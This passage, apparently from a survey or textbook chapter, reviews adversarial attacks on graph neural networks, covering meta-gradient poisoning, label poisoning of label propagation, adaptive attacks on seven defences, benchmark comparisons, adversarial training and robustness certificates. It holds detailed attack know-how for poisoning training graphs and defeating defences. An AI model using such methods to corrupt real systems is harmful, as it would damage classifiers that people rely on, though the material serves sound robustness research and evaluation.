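The training loss covers only the labelled nodes, and this affects which edges have a large meta-gradient. In a two-layer GCN, an edge has no influence on training if both its ends are more than two steps from every labelled node, so the indirect term of its meta-gradient is exactly zero.

Yoon, In and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*, measured how strongly this shapes the attack by counting the average number of flips for each type of node pair on CiteSeer, with 10% of the nodes labelled and a 5% budget.

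| Attack | Both labelled | One labelled | Neither labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | 4.5 | 177.5 | 0.5 |
| PGD without meta-gradients | 4.0 | 54.0 | 121.5 |

Nearly all of Metattack's flips touch a labelled node, though only about 19% of all possible pairs contain one. Yoon and colleagues traced this imbalance to the indirect term in three ways. The direct term was about the same size whether a pair had two, one or no labelled nodes, while the indirect term, which comes from training, was much larger near labelled nodes. Labelling more nodes spread the flips more evenly. Fixing the weights, which removes the indirect term, did too, but it made the attack much weaker.

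If most of the damage comes from bad model weights, the neighbourhoods of labelled nodes are a sensible place to attack, so the last result makes it hard to call the concentration there simply a mistake. The bias matters only to the extent that the attack misses better edges elsewhere.

Yoon and colleagues' attack, Metacon, changes how the surrogate trains. It makes a second copy of the graph with some edges missing and adds a contrastive loss on the unlabelled nodes. In the first version, Metacon-S, this loss is lower when the surrogate gives a node similar predictions in both copies and gives different nodes different predictions. Unlabelled nodes then also influence the surrogate's weights, so edges between them get a larger meta-gradient. Comparing all pairs of nodes is slow, so a second version, Metacon-D, compares the classes across the whole graph instead.

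The table shows the accuracy of a GCN trained on each poisoned graph at a 5% budget. The PGD attacks use fixed weights. AtkSE and GraD are earlier modifications of Metattack. AtkSE tries to stabilise the meta-gradient with momentum and altered copies of the graph, while GraD changes the attack loss to favour edges near correctly classified nodes.

| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PolBlogs | Cora-ML |
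|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 83.6% | 73.9% | 95.0% | 85.3% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 83.7% | 73.3% | 83.5% | 85.1% |
| PGD, Carlini–Wagner | 80.6% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 81.7% |
| AtkSE | 79.5% | 72.0% | 78.7% | 80.6% |
| Metattack | 76.9% | 65.9% | 76.6% | 76.4% |
| GraD | 76.8% | 66.4% | 75.1% | 76.1% |
| Metacon-D | 75.3% | 63.9% | 75.2% | 75.7% |

Metacon-D lowers accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points more than Metattack. Yoon and colleagues tuned Metacon's settings by grid search but ran the other attacks with their published settings, which could account for some of the difference. The bias towards labelled nodes therefore appears to be real but to have only a small effect. Using the meta-gradient matters more, since Metattack beats the better PGD attack by 1.6 to 5.3 points. The choice of loss for PGD is about as important, because with cross-entropy the transferred evasion attack has no effect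 on Cora.

Stabilising the gradient didn't help in this comparison, as AtkSE was weaker than plain Metattack on every dataset. But results for the same attack vary widely between papers. On Cora at a 5% budget, GraD reduced a GCN's accuracy from 83.6% to 76.8% in Yoon and colleagues' test, but only to 82.3% from the same clean accuracy in the DGA experiments. Metattack reduced the Cora accuracy of GAT, the network with learned attention, from 83.8% to 78.7% in Yoon and colleagues' test, but only from 84.1% to 83.6% in the DGA experiments. These gaps are bigger than Metacon's advantage, so a difference of one or two points between poisoning attacks in a single paper is weak evidence about which is better.

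### A poisoning problem with an exact solution

None of these graph attacks comes with a guarantee that it finds the most harmful change. Liu, Si and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, identified a simpler case in which such a guarantee is possible. The model is label propagation, which has no weights to learn. It keeps the labelled nodes at their given values and chooses the other values to make neighbours as similar as possible, by minimising

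½ Σ S_ij(ŷ_i − ŷ_j)²,

where S_ij is the weight of the edge between i and j. The task is regression, so the labels are real numbers, and the attacker changes those labels and leaves the features and edges alone.

The inner problem has the exact solution ŷ_u = K y_l, where y_l lists the given labels, ŷ_u the predicted ones, and K depends only on the graph. The attacker can substitute this formula for the whole training procedure, which leaves a single optimisation:

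maximise ½‖K(y_l + δ) − y_u‖² subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ d.

Here y_u contains the true values of the unlabelled nodes, δ contains the changes to the labels, and d is the budget. This is a trust-region problem, which means optimising a quadratic function inside a ball. It isn't convex and can have several local optima, but its structure is simple enough for an algorithm to find the global optimum.

On the three-node path, suppose nodes 1 and 3 have labels 0.8 and 0.4, and node 2's true value is 0.5. Label propagation predicts the average, 0.6, which is 0.1 too high. With a budget of d = 0.2, the attacker can change both labels by 0.141 in the same direction. Raising them moves the prediction to 0.741 and increases the error to 0.241. Lowering them moves the prediction to 0.459 and reduces the error to 0.041, but this is also a local optimum for the attacker, because any small adjustment within the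 budget makes the error even smaller. Gradient ascent that starts with the prediction below 0.5 can get stuck there.

Liu, Si and colleagues avoid this by starting with a small step in the direction that increases the existing error. Their algorithm then takes gradient steps until it reaches the surface of the ball, and continues along the surface. They prove that it converges to the global optimum in what they call the easy case, which in the example means that the clean prediction is not exactly right. If it were, raising and lowering the labels would be equally good for the attacker, and the gradient at the start would be zero. Adding a little random noise is enough to move the algorithm away from that point.

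An attacker who doesn't know the true values can use the clean predictions instead. The objective becomes ½‖Kδ‖², and the best δ has length d and points along the top right singular vector of K, in either direction. SepAttack's solution for features has the same form. In the example, the attacker then couldn't tell whether to raise or lower the labels. On the two regression datasets that Liu, Si and colleagues tested, not knowing the true values made little difference. On one, cadata, a change of length 3 to a label vector of length 37.4 raised the root mean squared error from about 0.2 to 0.3.

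The guarantee depends on the predictions being linear in whatever the attacker changes. In the ridge example, θ* = zy/(z² + 0.5) is linear in the label y but not in the input z. In label propagation, changing the features would alter the edge weights and therefore K itself, so Liu, Si and colleagues use ordinary gradient methods for that case. The guarantee also fails for classification, because the attacker can only flip whole labels and the problem becomes NP-hard. They again replace the flips with probabilities and follow gradients, which beat a greedy search at larger budgets on a text dataset. When labels are scarce, even greedy flips can sharply lower accuracy. On images of the digits 1 and 7, changing three training labels reduced it from 98.5% to 50%, which is chance level.

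## Measuring an attack fairly

Results for the same attack can differ by several points between papers, as they do for Metattack and GraD. The choice of measure, the target nodes and the attacker's knowledge of the defence all affect the result, sometimes more than the attack method does.

### An upper bound on robustness

Suppose a network's accuracy falls from 82% to 70% under an attack that stays within its budget. Its accuracy under the worst allowed change is at most 70%, but could be much lower, because the attack may have missed a more harmful change. A stronger attack tightens this upper bound, and a certificate gives a lower bound.

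On the three-node path, the smallest feature change that flips the prediction for node 2 has an ℓ2 length of 0.211. An attack that changes only node 3's feature needs a length of 0.345, so the prediction would look 1.6 times as robust as it is.

### Four measures

The table gives made-up results for five nodes. The attacker computes a separate perturbation for each node on model A at each of three budgets, then applies the ε = 0.2 perturbations to model B.

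| Node | A, no attack | A, ε = 0.1 | A, ε = 0.2 | A, ε = 0.3 | B, no attack | B, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| b | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| c | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| d | right | right | right | right | right | right |
| e | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right |

- Accuracy under attack is the share of all nodes that the model still classifies correctly. For model A at ε = 0.2, it is 1/5 = 20%.
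- The success rate is the share of initially correct predictions that the attack changes to wrong ones. At ε = 0.2, it is 3/4 = 75%.
- The smallest successful budget is 0.1 for node a, 0.2 for b and c, and more than 0.3 for d. The median is 0.2, but there is no mean because d never flips.
- The transfer ratio is 40/60 ≈ 67%, since accuracy falls by 40 points on model B and 60 on model A.

Counting every wrong prediction as a success would give a success rate of 80% instead of 75%, because the model had already misclassified node e before the attack. A poor model can also have a low success rate. A model that classifies only node d correctly, with or without the attack, has a success rate of 0% and an accuracy of 20%.

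The smallest successful budget depends on which budgets the tester tries, so node b might already flip at 0.11. The transfer ratio doesn't measure strength, since an attack that lowers both models' accuracy by one point has a ratio of 100%. On Cora-ML, for example, SepAttack and PGD had similar ratios, although PGD did more damage.

### Results over a range of budgets

An attacker can always reuse a perturbation from a smaller budget, so Mujkanovic and colleagues plot, for each budget, the lowest accuracy that any of their attacks reached at that budget or below. They call the result an envelope curve. The earlier text-graph attack did less damage at ε = 0.3 than at 0.2, so its envelope curve would stay at 62.1%.

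The relative area under the curve (RAUC) summarises an envelope curve in one number. It measures the area between the curve and the accuracy of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that ignores the edges. The area stops where the two meet, since beyond that point the owner would do better to discard the graph. The result is rescaled so that 0% matches the MLP and 100% means perfect accuracy.

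An MLP is a fair reference for edge attacks because changing the edges can't affect its predictions. For feature attacks, which can affect an MLP, Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest label propagation as the reference because it ignores the features.

### Adaptive attacks on seven defences

Until 2022, researchers usually tested a defended network with perturbations computed on an ordinary GCN. Such a test shows that the defence stops attacks designed for a different model. Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 published defences and attacked seven of them with full knowledge of how each worked. They chose the seven before running any experiments, and usually picked the most cited defence of each type.

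| Defence | How it works | How they adapted the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features | ignore edges that the filter would remove |
| SVD-GCN | replaces A with a low-rank approximation | use a simpler formula with stable gradients |
| ProGNN | learns a cleaned graph during training | attack several models trained with different random seeds |
| GRAND | trains on copies of the graph with some nodes' features blanked out | fix the random choices and start from an attack on ProGNN |
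| GNNGuard | gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes | keep gradients for edges below the filter's threshold |
| RGCN | gives less weight to uncertain hidden features | take gradients directly, with a numerical fix for poisoning |
| Soft-Median-GDC | replaces averaging with a soft median | change the distance calculation so that absent edges have gradients |

The attack on SVD-GCN shows why such changes matter. The defence keeps only the r strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix, and the gradient of that operation is unstable. For a change δA to the edges, the adapted attack therefore uses

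low-rank(A + δA) ≈ low-rank(A) + δA ∘ W, where W_ij = (P_ii + P_jj)/2.

P is the projection onto the r patterns that the defence keeps. W_ij estimates how much of a change to edge i–j the approximation will keep. On the three-node path with r = 2, the diagonal of P is (0.5, 1, 0.5), so W is 0.5 for a new edge 1–3 and 0.75 for edge 1–2. When computed exactly, the approximation keeps half of a small new edge 1–3, as estimated, but all of a small change to edge 1–2. The estimate is rough, but the attack uses it only to guide the search, and the final test uses the unmodified defence.

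The experiments used Cora-ML and CiteSeer with five data splits. They tested global attacks, which target the whole test set, and local attacks, which target single nodes, in both evasion and poisoning settings. Global budgets went up to 15% of the edges, and local budgets went up to twice the target's degree. The local attacks used 120 target nodes per split, each with between 1 and 25 neighbours.

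Area scores were on average 40% lower under the adaptive attacks than under attacks transferred from a GCN, and the difference was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Under global attack, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well as one. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in certain settings, but less than their designers had reported.

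SVD-GCN failed most severely, with accuracy falling to 24% and 9% in two of the four settings on Cora-ML. Its designers had already tried an adaptive attack, which took the edges that Nettack flipped, altered them to survive the low-rank step, and added the result to A. This produced a dense matrix of real numbers, which broke the rule that edges must be 0 or 1. The attack still did less damage than the later one, which flipped only whole edges, so a larger perturbation set does not make up for a poorly designed attack.

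Mujkanovic and colleagues also published their perturbed graphs as a quick first test for new defences. Passing this test is not enough to show that a defence is robust, because in 15 of 16 comparisons the strongest attack on a model was the one designed for it. But designing such an attack can take little time. Their first working attack took half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN.

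Some newer defences come with adaptive tests. *RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates extra labelled nodes and adds them to the attacked graph before training. On Cora, the robust network SG-GSR reached 79.1% accuracy with these nodes under an ordinary Metattack that changed 25% of the edges. Accuracy was 77.8% when the attacker could also alter the generated nodes' edges, and 76.9% when the attacker also took gradients through the step that selects edges, by treating its yes-or-no choices as a smooth function. The extra nodes still helped in that last test, where SG-GSR without them reached 74.5%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these tests don't establish immunity to other adaptive attacks.

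### Feature attacks remain largely untested

The 40% figure comes entirely from edge attacks. Of the seven defences, only SVD-GCN was also designed to protect features, by applying its low-rank approximation to the binary feature matrix. Its designers had tested this only with mixed attacks from Nettack, which mostly change edges.

In preliminary experiments, Mujkanovic and colleagues found that SVD-GCN was hardly more robust to feature changes than an ordinary GCN, even when the attack was not adapted to the defence, so they saw little reason to develop an adaptive attack. In their appendix on feature attacks, they give no results but recommend using a norm limit for continuous features, choosing an optimiser that respects it, and adapting the attack to the defence. They leave combined attacks on features and edges to later work, partly because it is unclear how to balance the two budgets.

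### Robustness by memorising the graph

In a transductive evasion test, the network has already seen the clean version of every test node during training. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) proves that this makes perfect robustness trivial to achieve. The model's owner can store the clean graph and use it at test time instead of the graph the model receives. On the three-node path, a model that stores (0.5, 0.3, −0.4) gives node 2 a score of 0.141 whatever the attacker does. Accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy, but the model also ignores every legitimate change to the data.

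Networks can learn something similar without an explicit copy. Gosch and colleagues trained a flexible network, GPRGNN, on attacked versions of Cora using self-training. In self-training, a first model predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes, which here included the test nodes, and the final model trains on those predictions. GPRGNN learned to match each node's features to its predicted label and almost ignored the edges, so even severe edge attacks hardly affected it. Most of the gain reported for the defence Xu and colleagues proposed in 2019 came from self-training. Without it, training on attacked graphs could even reduce robustness.

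The objection concerns evasion. In a poisoning test, the owner trains on the altered graph, so memorising that graph would only preserve the attack.

An inductive test prevents the model from memorising the test nodes:

1. Remove the validation and test nodes from the graph, with all their edges.
2. Train the network on what remains.
3. Put the test nodes and their edges back.
4. Attack the enlarged graph and measure accuracy on the test nodes.

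Gosch and colleagues use 20 labelled nodes per class for training and another 20 for validation. A tenth of all nodes form the test set, and the rest stay in the training graph without labels.

Transductive and inductive tests can give noticeably different results. On Cora-ML, PRBCD with a 5% budget left a GCN with 71.9% accuracy in Akhondzadeh and colleagues' transductive test and 66.5% in their inductive one. The training graphs also differed, so memorisation may explain only part of the gap.

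An inductive test doesn't rule out all memorisation. Suppose node 2 of the path is new and the model has stored the features of nodes 1 and 3. The model can then cancel any attack through the neighbours by restoring their stored features. The attacker can still flip node 2's prediction by changing that node's own feature, but has to change it by 0.42. Testers can check for such memorisation by making legitimate updates to some old nodes and seeing whether the predictions change.

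Gosch and colleagues also question budgets that apply only to the whole graph. Most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three neighbours, so an attacker with hundreds of edge changes can replace a node's entire neighbourhood, which may leave the node's correct label unclear. They therefore added a per-node limit of half the node's degree, rounded down. With a whole-graph budget of 25%, a GCN's accuracy was 38.0% without this limit and 48.5% with it. A node with a single neighbour gets a budget of 0, so the attacker cannot change its edges.

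### The 2026 benchmark

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* tests whether published rankings of attacks still hold when the attacks are evaluated with the same procedure. It compares six attacks that add or delete edges to change the prediction for a single node: Nettack, FGA, PGD, PR-BCD (also written PRBCD), SGA and GOttack. SGA searches only a small subgraph around the target, and GOttack restricts Nettack's search to certain structural types of node. The comparison also includes a simple random baseline, L1D-RND.

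The targets are four undefended networks (GCN, GraphSAGE, GIN and PNA) and nine defended ones, although the number of defences given in the paper's abstract is eight. The six datasets are Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed, the larger arXiv citation graph, and two networks of Wikipedia pages (Chameleon and Squirrel) in which linked pages often belong to different classes.

For each of five data splits, the transductive procedure tunes every network, including the surrogates the attacker uses to compute the changes, on clean validation data. It then trains the chosen version of each network three times and attacks 50 correctly classified nodes each time, with budgets of one to five edges. These nodes are the ten with the most neighbours, the ten with the fewest, the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest margins, and ten chosen at random.

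The paper reports 453,461 training runs, 354,501 for tuning and 98,960 for testing attacks, but its breakdown adds up to about 432,560. The tuning total also includes the 14,151 configurations themselves, and the attack total includes 6,750 feature-attack runs that the breakdown lists as expected but not carried out. The error doesn't affect the results, and tuning accounts for more than three quarters of the runs under either total.

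The table shows the percentage of target nodes misclassified after one edge change in the evasion setting.

| Network and dataset | L1D-RND | Nettack | FGA | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 13.2 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 32.1 |
| GCN, PubMed | 10.9 | 33.7 | 35.6 | 29.6 |
| GCN, Squirrel | 24.9 | 1.9 | 62.4 | 69.9 |
| GNNGuard, Cora | 6.3 | 6.8 | 6.7 | 8.1 |
| GNNGuard, PubMed | 6.5 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.3 |

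No attack is best on every dataset. On the three smaller citation graphs, Nettack was strongest against undefended networks in 36 of 48 evasion tests with budgets of two to five edges. On the Wikipedia graphs, its average rank was 5.48 out of seven, while FGA's was 1.92. Only three of the attacks finished on arXiv within 120 hours, and SGA was the strongest of them at every budget.

### When the random baseline wins

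At each step, L1D-RND randomly decides whether to add or remove an edge at the target. To add one, it draws a random set of nodes and connects the target to the one with the most neighbours. To remove one, it draws from the target's neighbours and cuts the edge to the one that scores highest on a simple measure of influence based on feature values. The method uses neither gradients nor a surrogate model.

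This baseline was the weakest attack on average against undefended networks on the citation graphs. Against defended networks, it had the highest misclassification rate in 19 of 45 evasion tests and 18 of 45 poisoning tests. Some of these leads are small. On PubMed with GNNGuard, for example, the difference between 6.5% and 4.3% is less than one standard deviation. Its results against GRAND are more convincing, because it was the best attack in 26 of 30 tests.

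The other attacks were computed on an undefended surrogate, so these wins do not show that gradients are useless against defences. Mujkanovic and colleagues had found that deleting edges works unusually well against GRAND. Gradient attacks on a GCN mostly add edges, while L1D-RND also deletes some, which may explain much of its success.

The benchmark also includes a version of PR-BCD that attacks the defended network directly, and its results differ only marginally from those of the surrogate version. But the seven-defence study found that direct gradients often fail until the attacker works around filters and numerical problems. The benchmark explicitly leaves out such tailored attacks, so it tests each defence against attackers who don't know the defence.

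### Effects of target choice and tuning

Nodes with many neighbours are much harder to attack with a fixed number of edges. On Cora, the three strongest attacks succeeded on an average of 88% of nodes with one neighbour and 6% of those with 14. Many earlier papers selected 40 targets with Nettack's method, which uses margins but not degrees. Adding degree as a criterion lowered success rates by 9.8 percentage points on average, and by about 26 points for PR-BCD against a GCN on PubMed with three edge changes.

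The benchmark's conclusion that high-degree nodes are inherently more robust depends partly on how we define the budget. One edge is half the neighbourhood of a node with two neighbours but a twentieth of the neighbourhood of a node with 20. Mujkanovic and colleagues set budgets relative to degree because the number of changes an attack needs usually grows in proportion to it.

Tuning the networks changed success rates by 5.2 points on average, with individual changes from −16.4 to 19.1 points. Tuned networks were generally easier to attack on Cora and CiteSeer but sometimes harder on PubMed. One attack's lead of two or three points over another on an untuned GCN could therefore easily disappear after tuning.

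The benchmark also includes a misleading success rate. On Chameleon, every attack on GNNGuard had a success rate of 0% because the defence had removed all the edges, so the network no longer used the graph.

In a smaller test, the benchmark ran versions of five attacks that change node features on undefended networks. Nettack again came first, with an average rank of 1.52, ahead of FGA with 2.56. Attacks succeeded on 94.9% of low-degree nodes and 11.9% of high-degree ones. These results are of little use for judging continuous perturbations, because the paper treats the features of all three citation graphs as binary, including PubMed's TF-IDF values.

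### What a continuous attack must report

A count of edge flips is easy to interpret, but "ε = 0.15" means little without more details about the attack. On the three-node path, an attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.15 can flip node 2's prediction. The table shows how changing one detail of the attack affects node 2's score of 0.141.

| Change to the attack | Node 2's score | Flipped? |
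|---|---|---|
| none | −0.032 | yes |
| ℓ2 limit of 0.15 instead of ℓ∞ | 0.041 | no |
| features recorded in units ten times smaller | 0.124 | no |
| access to node 3 only | 0.080 | no |
| ten steps of 0.01 from the original features | 0.026 | no |

The ℓ2 limit allows a smaller total change than the ℓ∞ limit. If the features are measured in units a tenth the size, their values become ten times larger and the learned weights ten times smaller, so a change of 0.15 has a tenth of its former effect. A paper should therefore state the norm, whether it applies to each node or the whole graph, and the typical size of the features.

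The description of an attack should state whether the attacker changes the features before or after preprocessing, because changes of the same size can have very different effects. GRAND, for example, divides each node's features by their sum. If a node is a paper with 16 words, each recorded as 1, doubling all 16 values before the division is a change of ℓ2 length 4, but the division cancels it. A change of the same length after the division would be much larger than the features themselves. If the attacker changes the features before preprocessing, the gradient also has to pass through the preprocessing step.

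**Accessible nodes.** Changing only node 3 does not change the prediction. Changing nodes 1 and 3 together lowers the score to 0.018, but the prediction still stays the same. An attack that needs all three nodes therefore does not show that a user with one account could succeed. A report of an attack should state how many nodes the attacker can change, how the attacker chose them, and whether they include the target.

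Testers should add steps and restarts until the accuracy stops falling. Ten steps of 0.01 can change each feature by at most 0.10, which is less than the budget allows, while 13 steps would flip the prediction. Restarts matter when the network has ReLUs, as in the earlier one-node example, where only random starts could succeed. If a paper reports only "PGD, ε = 0.2", we can't tell whether the network is robust or the search was too short.

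Random noise of the same size is an easy baseline for an attack. If each of the path's three features moves up or down by 0.15 at random, only one of the eight combinations flips node 2, whereas the gradient attack always flips it. An attack that barely beats such noise may succeed only because its budget is very large.

For binary data, an attack should be judged by its result after the perturbed values are converted back to discrete ones. Suppose a node has ten features equal to 1, each adding 0.05 to its score, and a constant term of −0.25, so the score is 0.25. A Frobenius budget of 2 allows four flips. The relaxed attack lowers all ten features by 0.63, which brings the score to −0.07 and changes the prediction. Four flips lower the score only to 0.05, so the discrete attack fails. Reporting the results before and after conversion shows how much of the apparent success depends on values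 that the data can't contain.

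## Training and proofs against continuous perturbations

The owner of a network can prepare for attacks by perturbing the data during training, so that the network learns weights that are robust to perturbations. Another way is to prove that no perturbation within a given budget changes a prediction.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for the weights that do best when the attacker does its worst:

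minimise over θ the maximum over allowed (A′, X′) of L(f_θ(A′, X′)).

In practice, the owner attacks the current network, takes one training step on the attacked data, and repeats. The owner fixes the weights first and the attacker responds, which is the reverse of the order in poisoning.

Xu and colleagues tried this for edge changes in 2019, using their relaxed attack for the inner maximisation. The share of Cora nodes that a GCN misclassified under attack fell from 28.0% to 22.0%. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* later attributed most of this gain to self-training.

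The inner search takes a lot of compute. If the owner runs PGD for 40 steps before each weight update, every update needs 40 extra forward and backward passes.

### A known direction instead of a search

In October 2026, Mafi and colleagues proposed replacing the search with a formula. Their separation theorem gives the feature perturbation ΔX* that moves a linearised GCN's scores the most, so the owner can compute it directly from the node degrees and the current weights. Their method, SepAT, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

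α × the average over labelled nodes of ‖f(X + ΔX*) − f(X)‖² + ‖f(X − ΔX*) − f(X)‖².

The penalty is small if the network's output at a node hardly changes when the features move along ΔX* in either direction. Both directions matter because of the ReLU. If a hidden unit's input is 0.1, raising it by 0.3 raises the output by 0.3, but lowering it by 0.3 lowers the output by only 0.1.

The worst direction depends on the network's weights, so SepAT updates it at every training step, which takes very little time. The rest of the added computation is two extra evaluations of the network. SepAT also increases the size of ΔX* gradually over the first 50 epochs (passes over the training data). Without this, training was erratic, and accuracy was worse both with and without an attack.

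The table shows a GCN's accuracy with a Frobenius budget of 10. The average gain is over five budgets from 2 to 10.

| Dataset | Clean, standard | Clean, SepAT | Attacked, standard | Attacked, SepAT | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.7% | 82.2% | 16.0% | 41.3% | 23.4 |
| CiteSeer | 69.9% | 68.2% | 15.4% | 33.2% | 15.1 |
| PubMed | 78.1% | 75.9% | 40.6% | 42.6% | 1.6 |

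SepAT recovers over a third of the lost accuracy on Cora and about a third on CiteSeer, with little loss of clean accuracy. On PubMed, it lowers clean accuracy by 2.2 points and raises accuracy under the strongest attack by 2.0 points, so it is hardly worth using there.

Mafi and colleagues suggest that SepAT does poorly on PubMed because it protects the feature direction w₁ but not the way the attack spreads over the nodes. This explanation is strange because the ΔX* in the penalty includes both. The number of labelled nodes may matter more. With 20 labels per class, the penalty covers 60 of PubMed's 19,717 nodes, or 0.3%, compared with 5% of Cora's. The penalty doesn't use the labels, so extending it to every node would be an easy way to test this.

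The attacked accuracies are also likely too high. Mafi and colleagues call them "worst-case", but they tested only ΔX* and −ΔX*, the type of perturbation used in training, and they acknowledge that they did not test SepAT against adaptive attacks in other directions. On undefended GCNs, PGD did more damage than this attack on both Cora and CiteSeer. Running PGD on the defended network would be the obvious first test. Until then, 41.3% is only an upper bound on worst-case Cora accuracy at this budget.

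### Why smaller weights are not enough

Making a linear GCN's weights smaller reduces the effect of a perturbation, but it also shrinks the margins. On the three-node path, halving the weight W from 1 to 0.5 halves the effect of any feature change, but also lowers node 2's score from 0.141 to 0.070. The attacker still needs an ℓ2 change of 0.211 to flip the prediction.

Mafi and colleagues conclude that a penalty on the largest singular value of the weights can't improve robustness. They show that rescaling the weights doesn't help, but a penalty can do more than rescale them, because larger margins still lower the training loss.

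| Weights | Score | Length of the weight vector | Smallest ℓ2 change that flips the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| (0.36, 0.48) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

If training has to keep the score at 0.3, a penalty on the length of the weight vector favours the second set of weights, which is more robust. SepAT's penalty has the same weakness under rescaling, since it is zero when all the network's weights are zero. In both cases, the classification loss has to keep the weights from shrinking to zero.

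Weight norms also appear in a bound by Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*. For a feature attack of size ε, they bound how far a GCN's output can move by ε times a factor for the graph and, for each layer, the factor

2^t‖W_start‖ + 2^(t+1)‖W_opt‖,

where t is the number of training epochs, W_start contains the initial weights and W_opt the weights that training approaches. The bound suggests starting with small weights and stopping early. Starting at exactly zero is no good, because the network then learns badly.

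The bound is numerically useless after 200 epochs, since 2^200 is about 10^60. Ennadir and colleagues note that 1 + ηL can replace the 2, where η is the learning rate and L limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change. If ηL is 0.01, the factor after 200 epochs is about 7. But once training is finished, the model's owner can measure the weights directly. A small bound also doesn't guarantee robust predictions, because the margins may be small as well. The experiments are better evidence that the starting weights matter, with gaps of up to 50% between initialisation methods under attack.

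### Orthonormal weights and expected robustness

GCORN, a defence from Abbahaddou's thesis, is a GCN that keeps its weight matrices orthonormal during training, meaning that the columns of each matrix have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. On Cora, the first layer of a GCN with 16 hidden units has a 1,433 × 16 weight matrix. If this matrix is orthonormal, feature changes in 16 independent directions pass through it at full strength, and changes perpendicular to all of them have no effect.

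The benefit comes from treating the 16 directions equally. A layer that passes one feature at full strength and another at a quarter has norm 1, the same as an orthonormal layer. But if the useful information is in the second feature, the layer weakens it while passing an attack on the first in full.

Orthonormal weights also lead to a simple certificate. Each layer's weights have norm 1, and a ReLU never enlarges the difference between two inputs. Under a Frobenius budget ε, node t's prediction in a two-layer GCN therefore can't change if

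margin of t > √2 · ‖a_t‖ · ε,

where a_t is row t of Â². The factor √2 allows for the true class's score falling while another rises. On the path, ‖a_t‖ is 0.563 for node 1, so a margin of 0.3 would be safe up to ε ≈ 0.377. For other weight matrices, the right-hand side is multiplied by ‖W₀‖ · ‖W₁‖.

Abbahaddou connects orthonormality to expected robustness, which measures how well a network withstands perturbations on average, over many graphs and many perturbations of each graph. The bound just used applies to every perturbation, so it also limits the average effect.

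Expected robustness can be far higher than worst-case robustness. On the three-node path, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 can always flip node 2, but a random change of that length flips it only about 8% of the time. The difference is much greater in larger graphs. Cora's feature matrix has 3,880,564 entries, so a random change to all of them typically moves only about 1/1,970 of its length along any given direction. Expected robustness is therefore a reasonable measure for noisy sensors, but a high value is little evidence that a model can withstand a deliberate attack.

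### Interval bounds

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to prove that a prediction is safe. Every uncertain number becomes a range, and the ranges pass through the network. If each feature on the three-node path can change by up to 0.1, node 2's score is

0.141 ± (0.408 + 0.333 + 0.408) × 0.1, or between 0.026 and 0.256.

The whole range is positive, so no allowed change flips the prediction. The bound is exact for this one-layer network. It certifies node 2 up to ε ≈ 0.122, and beyond that an attack succeeds.

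Interval arithmetic becomes less precise when an uncertain number appears more than once in a calculation. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6, then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two x's as separate numbers and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

Uncertain edges cause this problem even in one layer, because an edge's weight also affects the degrees. Suppose the weight w of edge 1–2 can be anywhere from 0.3 to 1. Node 2's score then lies between 0.031 and 0.141, so the prediction is safe. Interval arithmetic can't prove this:

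1. Node 1 contributes 0.5w/√((1 + w)(2 + w)). The smallest value combines w = 0.3 on top with w = 1 below, giving 0.061.
2. Node 2 contributes 0.3/(2 + w), which is at least 0.100.
3. Node 3 contributes −0.4/√(2(2 + w)), which is at least −0.187.
4. The lower bound is therefore −0.025.

No single value of w produces all three of these contributions.

### Polynomial zonotopes

Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2024), in *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features*, avoid much of this loss by keeping track of which uncertain numbers belong together. They represent the possible values of a layer as a polynomial zonotope, which is a set of the form

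C + Σ G_i × (a product of powers of the α's) + Σ H_j β_j, with every α and β between −1 and 1.

C, G_i and H_j are fixed matrices. Each α stands for one original uncertainty, such as an edge weight, and has the same value wherever it appears. Each β stands for an error whose connection to other quantities the method doesn't track.

In the example, the weight becomes w = 0.65 + 0.35α, and the degrees become d₁ = 1.65 + 0.35α and d₂ = 2.65 + 0.35α, with the same α. Addition and multiplication keep the expressions polynomial, so these steps are exact. The normalisation also needs 1/√d, which isn't a polynomial. Ladner and colleagues replace it with a straight line or a higher-order polynomial and add an error term large enough to cover the difference. They do the same for activation functions.

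A straight line fits 1/√d₂ to within 0.002 here, and 1/√d₁ to within 0.007. The error is larger for node 1 because the curve bends more at low degrees. Even so, the result is much tighter than with intervals:

| Method | Lowest score | Highest score | Proves node 2 safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact range | 0.031 | 0.141 | yes |
| interval arithmetic | −0.025 | 0.256 | no |
| shared α, straight lines | 0.028 | 0.141 | yes |

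Ladner and colleagues ran a similar test on a triangle of three nodes with one uncertain edge and one node with uncertain features. After two layers, the intervals were so wide that plotting them would have made the other results barely visible.

For an unweighted graph, the method lets each uncertain edge have any weight from 0 to 1. The proof then covers every combination of present and absent edges, as well as the fractional weights in between. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the final set, the prediction is safe. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the set may include scores that no allowed graph produces.

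### What the zonotope method can verify

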